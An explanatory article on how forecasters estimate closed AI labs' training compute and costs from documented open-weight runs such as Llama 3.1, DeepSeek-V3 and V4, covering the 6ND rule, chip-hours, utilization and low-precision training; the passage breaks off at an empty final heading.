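# Estimating closed AI labs' training efficiency from open models

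## What forecasters are trying to estimate, and why open models are needed

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), roughly one addition or multiplication. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly running text through the model, checking how well it predicted what came next, and adjusting the parameters. Since 2023, the companies with the strongest models have mostly not published their compute figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. Much of the data for these estimates comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because some of their developers also publish how they trained them.

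Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, the developer uses example answers, ratings and practice problems to turn the model into a usable product. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or "experts", and most of the parameters are not used for that token. Training compute therefore depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token.

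### From operations to GPU-hours and dollars

The arithmetic runs on specialised chips, mostly GPUs, and each type of chip has a published peak speed. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, puts typical utilization at 30–50% for large runs. Compute then follows from chip-time:

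training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, from its developer's report of about 2,500 days on V100 chips. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations a second, so at an assumed utilization of 30%, the estimate is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Those 2,500 chip-days also equal 60,000 GPU-hours, which can be multiplied by an hourly rental price to get a cost in dollars. DeepSeek-V3's much-quoted cost of about $5.6 million was calculated this way, from 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour, according to a worked example in *DeepResearchEval* (2026).

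Forecasters can also estimate training compute from cost. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used that to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The range spans a factor of nine, which is about what one should expect from such an imprecise cost figure.

If a developer publishes the parameter and token counts, forecasters can estimate training compute without the chip details. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pretraining tokens imply just under 10²⁵ FLOP, excluding any post-training.

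### What the number is for

The most direct use of these estimates is to project costs. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because chips improved. To project the price of a frontier run in 2028, a forecaster extends that trend, and many of its most recent data points are closed models. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) equated 10²³ FLOP with training costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The big closed runs use hundreds or thousands of times that much compute.

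Forecasters also use compute to predict when AI will reach future capabilities, and the best evidence that this can work comes from a closed lab. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of small models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is training compute and a, b and c are constants, accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began. Outsiders use a much cruder method. They estimate how capability has risen with compute, then project when some developer will be able to afford ten times as much. To do this, they need to know how much compute existing models used. OpenAI published its curve but rescaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1, so outsiders can see the curve's shape but not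 the actual amounts of compute.

Regulators need to know models' training compute because some of them have written it into rules. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold for regulating models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated to be above this threshold, and it could not confidently rule out another 22. The number of models above a threshold affects how many companies a rule covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and a median of 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. A regulator could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far and cover every model within a factor of ten of it. In the paper's median forecast, that rule covers a stable 14 to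 16 models. But applying it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which the developer may well not have published.

The last use is judging who can compete. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving customers. Whether a company with far less can keep up depends on how much of that compute the capabilities require. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026 open models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months on a general capability index, and six to seven months on cyber tasks. If open developers managed that with a small fraction of the closed labs' training compute, the barrier to entry is lower than the closed labs' compute budgets suggest. If the closed labs are more efficient than outsiders assume, and trained on modest amounts of compute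 themselves, their budgets are also a poor guide to what a competitor needs.

### Who stopped publishing, and who still does

The turning point for disclosure came in March 2023, when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems.

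*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose nine facts about compute, such as how much went into the final training run, on what hardware, and for how long. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0%, Google 11%, Meta 22% and DeepSeek 44%. Only IBM and the enterprise software company Writer scored 100%, and no other company disclosed the compute of its final training run. Wan and colleagues add that the models with the highest outside estimates of compute come from the developers that disclose least.

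The fullest disclosures come from companies that train comparatively small models, and open weights don't guarantee that the training run is documented. But forecasters can estimate training compute without a FLOP figure from the developer if they know the number of parameters and training tokens. Anyone can count the parameters of a downloaded model, and Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta, all open-weight developers, disclose the size of their training data. Open-weight developers can also disclose less over time. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

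### The inference and its missing term

Forecasters get from the documented models to the undocumented ones in one step. They find an open model that is about as capable as the closed one, compute what it took to train, and adjust for how efficient the closed lab is:

closed model's compute ≈ compute of an open model with equal capability ÷ the closed lab's relative efficiency

Relative efficiency here means the compute the open developer needs to reach a given capability, divided by the compute the closed lab needs to reach it. If the open run took 10²⁵ FLOP and the closed lab is four times as efficient, the estimate for an equally capable closed model is 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the closed lab is half as efficient, perhaps because it trained its model a year earlier with older methods, the estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

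Nobody outside the closed lab can observe this efficiency factor. Measuring it directly would require dividing the open model's compute by the closed model's compute, which is the quantity forecasters are trying to estimate. They therefore have to estimate the factor from other evidence or assume a value, usually one near 1. Epoch AI does a version of this when it has only benchmark scores. It fits the relation between scores and compute on models with known compute, preferably ones of similar efficiency, and uses the fit to estimate the closed model's compute. Epoch AI declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because the model came out later than the others. Methods had improved in the meantime, so its true compute was probably lower than its scores would suggest.

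The numerator is also less certain than it looks, because "equal capability" depends on the test. In DeepSeek's own evaluations, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its highest-effort mode beats OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks but falls marginally short of GPT-5.4, and it trails Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge tests. DeepSeek places the model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. One forecaster might match its compute to GPT-5.2, while another who cares about factual knowledge might match it to a weaker closed model. Post-training complicates the pairing further, because the figure of just under 10²⁵ FLOP leaves out the compute it required. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them.

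### Needed, used and spent

Much of the confusion in public arguments about AI costs comes from conflating three claims. The first is about the least compute anyone would need to reach a given capability at a given date. The second is about how much compute a particular lab used in the final training run of a particular model. The third is about how much money the lab spent in total to develop that model.

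An open model's training run is strong evidence of how much compute a capability requires. If a developer trained the model with compute C, its capabilities can be reached with C or less, and the minimum is below C if the developer used compute inefficiently.

An open model's training compute is much weaker evidence of how much compute a closed lab used than of how much the capability requires. Suppose an open model took 10²⁵ FLOP and a closed model matches its capability exactly. Each run's compute is an upper bound on the minimum needed, but that doesn't tell us which run used more. The closed lab could have used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP thanks to unpublished methods, or 10²⁶ because it reached the capability first, before more efficient methods existed. So if DeepSeek reached a capability with a given amount of compute, it doesn't follow that OpenAI used the same amount, or that any extra compute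 OpenAI used was wasted.

Going from use to spending requires a separate estimate, since the final training run is only part of the cost. IBM, one of the few companies to have itemised a model's cost, told Wan and colleagues that Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million in total: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. Even a perfect estimate of the pretraining run would have understated the total by a factor of five. Writer spent about $6 million of a $7–8 million total on compute and around $1.5 million on research and development. Both companies were developing small models in the same year, yet the final run's share of the total differs about fourfold between them, so there is no standard multiplier for converting a closed lab's final-run cost into its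 total cost.

Company-wide figures are even further from the cost of a training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is a company's infrastructure bill for three months, so it isn't directly comparable to the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, which is a rental price for training one model.

### How rough the estimates are

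Epoch AI gives the entries in its database confidence grades, which offer a first idea of how far to trust the figures. It defines each grade as a 90% interval, so the true value should fall inside it nine times out of ten. The last column of the table converts the error into time, using the 4.4-fold yearly growth in training compute.

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical basis | Equivalent time on the growth trend |
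|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× either way | The developer published the figures, or nearly everything needed to calculate them | about 9 months |
| Likely | within 10× | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format on the chips | about 19 months |
| Speculative | within 31× | Training time and hardware are guesses from a plausible range | about 28 months |

Open models with published sizes and token counts tend to fall in the top row. Epoch AI's example for the bottom row is GPT-4, because its estimate depends on secondhand reports about how long OpenAI trained the model and on what. The central estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Taken literally, the grade implies a range from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which extends from far below the European threshold to far above it. Yet in its list of models over 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI treats GPT-4 as known to have exceeded that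 threshold. The grades are coarse, and the real uncertainty about a well-studied model can be much narrower than its grade implies.

Estimating a closed model from an open one adds the error in their relative efficiency, so a Confident figure for the open model does not guarantee a Confident figure for the closed one. If the open run's compute and the relative efficiency are each uncertain by 3×, the estimate for the closed model could be off by as much as 9×. Even if the two errors are independent, the 90% interval widens to nearly 5×, which puts the closed model in the Likely row.

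## Compute and cost figures from documented open training runs

When a developer publishes enough to calculate training compute both by counting operations and from chip-time, readers can check the two results against each other. Meta published enough to do this for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, and DeepSeek did the same for DeepSeek-V3 five months later.

### Counting operations

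The count starts with a single token. As it passes through the model, each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition, so about two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. That gives the rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

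Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a passage twice if the model trains on it twice.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning that every parameter is active for every token, so its training compute is 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reports the same figure.

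The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated pretraining compute is 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's figure. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

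The rule is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism language models use to relate each token to earlier ones. That computation depends on the length of the text rather than on the number of parameters. The chipmaker NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for training Llama 3.1 405B on one sequence of 8,192 tokens, while the rule gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶, which is 8% lower. The gap widens for longer texts, and Meta used sequences of up to 128,000 tokens late in pretraining. But an error of this size is small compared with the threefold margin in Epoch AI's best confidence grade.

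Older published totals match what the rule gives almost exactly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 5.63 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ and 5.63 × 10²³. This is weak evidence that the rule is accurate, because the published totals may come from the same formula.

### Working from chip-time

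NVIDIA gives the H100, the chip Meta used, a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million H100-hours to train, according to *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects by a developer of open models. Multiplying the chip-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour and by the peak speed gives the most operations the chips could have performed. Dividing the counted operations by that maximum gives the implied utilization.

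| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 (pretraining) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations counted (6ND) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 30.8 million | 2.664 million |
| Operations possible at peak speed | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Implied utilization | 35% | 35% |

Meta's own measurements roughly confirm its figure. It reports 41% utilization on 16,384 GPUs while training was running, and says that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. Multiplying 41% by 90% gives about 37%. This shows that the published token count and chip-hours are consistent with each other, though the check isn't fully independent because Meta had to count operations to measure utilization.

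A forecaster who knew only the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 could assume the typical utilization of 30–50% and estimate 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the counted figure. The 35% utilization is relative to the 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format whose peak is twice as high.

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 11.6 times fewer chip-hours than Llama 3.1 405B's and required 11.5 times fewer operations. Nearly all of the saving therefore came from doing less arithmetic, mostly because DeepSeek-V3 has 11 times fewer active parameters. Engineering still mattered, because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. When the experts are on different machines, the chips have to send tokens back and forth. DeepSeek found that this took about as much time as the computation itself, so it wrote software to do both at once.

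The two methods can differ by much more than this. Meta's Llama 4 models, from April 2025, are also mixtures of experts, with 17 billion active parameters each. Their model card, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces, gives about 40 trillion tokens and 5.0 million H100-hours for the smaller model, Scout. The operation count is 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilization of only 23%. The implied utilization for the larger model, Maverick, is 26%. Communication between experts could explain these low figures, as could image processing, which the rule may not capture well. A forecaster who knew only Scout's chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.7 times the counted figure. Errors like this are why Epoch AI's *Estimation* favors counting operations when the developer has published enough information.

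### From chip-hours to dollars

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million covers three stages. Pretraining took 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At $2 an hour, these cost $5.328 million, $238,000 and $10,000.

The $2 is DeepSeek's assumed rental price, and the total depends on it. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, calculates a cost of $4.12 million for Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which used 2,048 A100 chips for 504 hours. That is about $4 per chip-hour for an older and slower chip. At that price, DeepSeek-V3 would have cost $11 million. Chip-hours and FLOP are therefore better for comparing models than dollar figures from different sources. Any dollar comparison should at least use the same hourly price throughout. At $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 405B would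 have cost about $62 million.

### The published series

The table below applies the 6ND rule to the main models in three open families. The figures for the first two Llama generations come from the survey. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the token counts for DeepSeek-V4. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the count for Alibaba's Qwen3 family. All the compute figures cover only pretraining.

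| Model | Active parameters (total) | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-time, cost and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 65B | 1.4T | 5.5 × 10²³ | About 1.0M A100-hours |
| Llama 2 70B | 70B | 2T | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.7M A100-hours; smaller siblings are extra |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.8M H100-hours; smaller siblings are extra |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17B (109B) | 40T | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.0M H100-hours; no FLOP figure, chip count or run length |
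| Llama 4 Maverick | 17B (400B) | 22T | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.38M H100-hours; same gaps as Scout |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37B (671B) | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.788M H800-hours, $5.576M; excludes research and experiments |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13B (284B) | 32T | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Names no datasets |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49B (1.6T) | 33T | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Names no datasets |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 36T | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Estimate assumes the model saw all 36T tokens |

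Training compute doesn't rise steadily from one generation to the next. The largest run in the table is from 2024, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much more capable model from 2026, used about a quarter as much compute. Parameter count is also an unreliable guide to training compute. Qwen3-8B has less than a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's active parameters, but its pretraining took about half as much compute because it was trained on much more text.

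Meta has also become less open. Its Llama 3 report gave the training compute, the number of GPUs and their utilization. For Llama 4, the *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models found no figures for FLOP, number of chips or training time. It also found no total that included experiments, and no sources for synthetic data (training text generated by other models).

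Some releases in such a series continue an earlier model's training. An unsigned web page, also titled *DeepSeek-V4*, describes DeepSeek-V3.2 as DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 946 billion additional tokens. If that is right, the new training took only 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but the finished model's total training compute is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI counts the underlying model's compute for this reason. A forecaster who left it out would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had become 17 times more efficient.

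### Does a series isolate changes in efficiency?

It should be easier to tell what improved between successive models from one developer than between models from different developers. If Meta's model does better than Alibaba's for the same compute, the cause could be the data, the staff, the software or the chips. Fewer of these should change between two Meta models.

Llama 2 and Llama 3 support this only in part. Meta kept nearly the same architecture, which rules out one explanation, and attributes the gains mainly to better data and larger scale. But much else changed. The training data grew from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion, and Meta rebuilt its filtering, partly by using Llama 2 to help select web pages. It moved training from a research cluster to its production clusters. It also changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which raised the average length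 of an English token from 3.17 characters to 3.94. The same number of tokens therefore holds 24% more English text, an efficiency gain that the 6ND rule doesn't count. Comparing the two generations can't separate the effect of better data from the effect of 45 times more compute.

Before training Llama 3 405B, Meta predicted the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. It trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP and measured how the probability they gave to correct answers rose with compute. It then used those models and the Llama 2 family to estimate what accuracy a given probability corresponds to. The forecast extrapolated over almost four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. At least on this benchmark, the relation between probability and accuracy carried over from Llama 2 to Llama 3 well enough to be useful, even with a different data mix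 and tokenizer.

The step from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 is harder to interpret. Before post-training, Maverick scores 85.5 on the knowledge test MMLU, against 85.2 for Llama 3.1 405B, and 61.2 against 53.5 on the mathematics test MATH. It is slightly worse on a multilingual test. On these results, Meta matched its earlier flagship with 17 times less compute in under nine months. But it had also switched from a dense model to a mixture of experts, started training on images as well as text, and collected new data. Meta also trained Behemoth, a much larger "teacher" model that produces outputs for smaller models to learn from. Behemoth was still in training when Meta released Scout and Maverick, and the 17-fold figure leaves out its compute. If much of Maverick's ability comes from Behemoth, the true saving is far smaller.

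Scout and Maverick should make an even better comparison, since the same team released them on the same day with the same number of active parameters. Scout used 1.8 times as much compute, yet before post-training it scored lower on every benchmark in the model card's comparison of the two, with 79.6 on MMLU and 50.3 on MATH. The obvious difference is that Maverick has 400 billion total parameters and Scout has 109 billion. A larger pool of experts apparently helps even when each token uses the same number of parameters, and 6ND does not account for this. Using Scout rather than Maverick as the reference for a closed model would therefore give a much higher estimate of the compute needed for a given capability.

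A more recent technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), compares V4.1-Flash with V4-Pro before post-training, using the same internal tests, and finds their performance on par. The report lists V4.1-Flash's active parameters as "8B/16B", against 49 billion for V4-Pro. Even at 16 billion, V4.1-Flash would have needed about 100 trillion training tokens, three times V4-Pro's total, to use as much compute, and it almost certainly used less. DeepSeek partly credits better selection of training data, but it also added images to the data and redesigned how the model stores earlier text, so the contribution of each change is unclear.

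I would therefore trust a series of training runs as evidence that the compute needed for a capability has fallen, and roughly how far, provided that the totals include the compute used for any teacher model. The series is much weaker evidence of why the compute fell.

### What the published figures leave out

The largest omission from these figures is usually experiments. DeepSeek says its $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Interconnects guesses that the pretraining experiments took two to four times the compute of the published run. Its author imagines thousands of trial runs on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, each using between the compute-optimal amount of data and a trillion tokens.

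The guess depends heavily on where in that range the experiments fall. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, so 78 such experiments would use as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, roughly the compute-optimal amount, takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so it would take 27,000 of those to use the same compute. Two to four times the final run is plausible if DeepSeek ran a few hundred of the larger kind. It ran at least some sizeable experiments to check that the 8-bit format was safe, training models at two sizes on about a trillion tokens each, a fifteenth of the data in the final run.

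Post-training needs experiments too. Interconnects reports that Tülu 3, an open post-training project, fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe. A compute estimate for the released model would include only one of them.

The chip-hours and operation count published for a model also exclude any runs the developer abandoned before starting again. Chip-hours do include time lost to smaller failures, but operation counts don't. Meta's 405B run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected and most of those due to hardware. DeepSeek says it never had to roll back DeepSeek-V3's training to an earlier point, so its published hours probably include little repeated work.

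Published figures for a model also often omit the other models in its family. The Llama 2 paper, as quoted in the online discussion *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, gives 3.3 million A100-hours for the whole family, about twice what the 70B model alone needed.

Preparing data also takes compute. For post-training, Meta had its models write most of the training examples, typically generating 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and keeping the best. It repeated the cycle of data collection and training six times. DeepSeek-V3's post-training used outputs from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, whose own training is not included in the 5,000 hours. Those hours are only 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's total, and that share would be a very misleading guide to how much compute post-training takes for a developer without such a model to learn from.

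Cost figures based on a price per GPU-hour also leave out researchers' salaries. DeepSeek-V3's report lists 139 technical authors, and according to Interconnects, employing them could easily cost DeepSeek more than $10 million a year, nearly twice the published cost of the training run.

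## Differences in chips, number formats and utilization between labs

Two estimates of the cost of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B differ by a factor of two, although both cover the same number of operations. Meta's 30.8 million H100-hours come to about $62 million at $2 an hour. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the cost at $1.95 per million tokens, or about $30 million for Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimate is lower because it assumes a chip costs $1.42 an hour before any rental margin, and because its benchmark speeds imply about 21 million chip-hours rather than 31 million. The benchmark ran on 2,304 chips, probably with better software, whereas Meta had to coordinate 16,384 chips and recover from hundreds of failures.

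Two labs with equal training compute can differ in their chips' peak speed, number format, utilization and price per chip-hour. These differences don't affect compute efficiency. A lab that buys faster chips pays less for each operation, but training its model still takes the same number of operations.

### 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic

Chips do arithmetic faster but less precisely when they store each number in fewer bits. An H100's peak speed doubles to 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, according to DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*.

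DeepSeek-V3's pretraining averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, which is about 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak and 17% of its 8-bit peak. Neither percentage is an exact measure of utilization, because DeepSeek used 8-bit for only part of the computation and kept attention, the input and output layers and some other sensitive parts in 16-bit or higher. Including the chip-hours for later training stages lowers the average to 3.3 × 10¹⁴.

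Either utilization percentage gives a valid estimate if the forecaster multiplies it by the peak it was calculated from. Someone who knew DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours, heard that the run was 8-bit and assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would estimate 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.3 times the counted figure.

In practice 8-bit training is less than twice as fast as 16-bit training, because some of the work stays in 16-bit and the chips still have to wait for data. In Patel and Nishball's benchmarks of Llama 3.1 405B, the chips reached 54% of their 16-bit peak but only 43% of their 8-bit peak, which makes the 8-bit run about 1.6 times as fast. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 2,000 chips, the same calculation gives 1.3 times.

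Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so two models with equal training compute in its database may have cost quite different amounts to train. This is reasonable for comparing capabilities if 8-bit arithmetic does little harm to the model. DeepSeek's trials support that, since the loss of its 8-bit models stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions.

### 4-bit training

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also support 4-bit training. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives their peak 4-bit speed as four times the 16-bit speed on the GB200 and six times on the later GB300. A 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these, so NVIDIA's format groups numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale factor.

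NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 4-bit and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher by the end. It scored almost the same as the 8-bit model on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro (62.58 against 62.62) but lower on coding (56.7 against 59.5). NVIDIA didn't report training times, so the experiment doesn't show how much time 4-bit training saves.

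By 2026 NVIDIA was using the 4-bit format for full-size models. It pretrained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which has 12 billion active parameters, on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 55 billion, on 20 trillion. The 6ND rule gives 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Ultra, twice DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. To check how much 4-bit training reduced accuracy, NVIDIA copied the partly trained Ultra at three points and trained each copy on another 74 billion tokens in 16-bit. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. But the copies had already done nearly all their training in 4-bit, so the test can't show how good an Ultra trained entirely in 16-bit would have been.

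Even these runs are not entirely 4-bit. NVIDIA kept the last 15% of Ultra's layers in higher precision, along with several other components. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was necessary by putting every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model in 4-bit. Training broke down after about 300 billion tokens, even with the paper's best recipe. If 15% of the arithmetic has to stay in 16-bit, the maximum speedup over a 16-bit run falls from 4x to 2.8x on a GB200, and from 6x to 3.4x on a GB300.

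Finding a good recipe for 4-bit training is expensive. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better early on. A closed lab that has run such tests may already train its largest models in 4-bit. Outsiders couldn't tell this from a FLOP estimate, and would overestimate the training cost if they assumed 16-bit.

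### Different chips

To comply with regulations, NVIDIA cut the speed of the links between H800 chips in a server to 400 gigabytes a second, from 900 on the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek worked around the slower links. The company avoided splitting individual layers across chips during training, which needs fast links. It also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, and set aside some of each chip's processing units to handle communication. DeepSeek reached about the same utilization relative to the 16-bit peak as Meta had on H100s, though 8-bit arithmetic helped. A developer with less skilled engineers would probably have lost much more to the slow links.

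Closed labs train on different chips. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs, while OpenAI has trained mainly on NVIDIA GPUs. Some Chinese developers use Huawei's Ascend chips. Each chip family has its own peak speed, interconnect and software, so utilization measured on NVIDIA H800s is weak evidence of utilization on TPUs or Trainium.

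The date of a training run narrows down which chips it could have used. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that developers had completed frontier-scale training only on H100s, H200s (a version with more memory) and TPUs, because the GB200 was still too unreliable and its software too immature. A forecaster can therefore rule out large GB200 runs for closed models released before then.

For later models, the GB200 makes each operation cheaper. Its 16-bit peak is 2.5 times the H100's, and Patel and Nishball estimate that it costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run, so at equal utilization it does roughly 1.6 times as much arithmetic per dollar. NVIDIA's own benchmark results, reported by Constellation Research, show training 2.6 times as fast per chip as on the previous generation, which would give about the same saving. The benchmark doesn't measure how much of that speed is lost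 to breakdowns during a run lasting months.

### How much utilization varies

Utilization arguably matters little, because the published figures for large runs have varied less than twofold in six years. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM reached 30% on a single chip in 2019, and Google's PaLM reached 46% on about 6,000 TPUs in 2022. In 2024, Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B, depending on the number of chips and the length of the text. MegaScale, a training system from ByteDance, reached 55% on 12,000 GPUs the same year. In 2025, Meta reported 39% for Llama 4 on 32,000 GPUs. Software kept improving, but clusters also grew, and larger clusters lose more time to communication. If closed labs are in the same range, assuming 40% would rarely be wrong by more than about a third.

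Developers tend to publish utilization figures from well-tuned runs while they are going smoothly. The published chip-hours for Llama 4 Scout and Maverick imply utilization of only 23% and 26%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis of two Chinese companies, assumes 15–35% for pretraining on H800s instead of Epoch AI's usual 30–50%, because the chip has weaker memory and links. Reinforcement learning runs at even lower utilization. DeepSeek-V3 is at the top of the 15–35% range. Combining the low end of that range with the high end of the published figures gives 15–55%, which is nearly a fourfold difference in chip-hours.

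Utilization also changes quickly on the same hardware. When Patel and Nishball compared successive versions of NVIDIA's software on 128 H100s, 16-bit utilization for a GPT-3-sized model rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December.

Some of the variation in utilization comes only from differences in which operations are counted. DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 273 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. Under the 6ND rule, each token takes 222 billion operations, which gives a utilization of 35%. DeepSeek reports 38.9% when it includes attention, which raises the count to about 250 billion, and 43.7% when it also includes the unused half of the attention grid, which links each token to later ones. All three percentages are correct, but a forecaster who combined the 43.7% with a 6ND count would underestimate the chip-hours by about a fifth.

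### From FLOP to dollars

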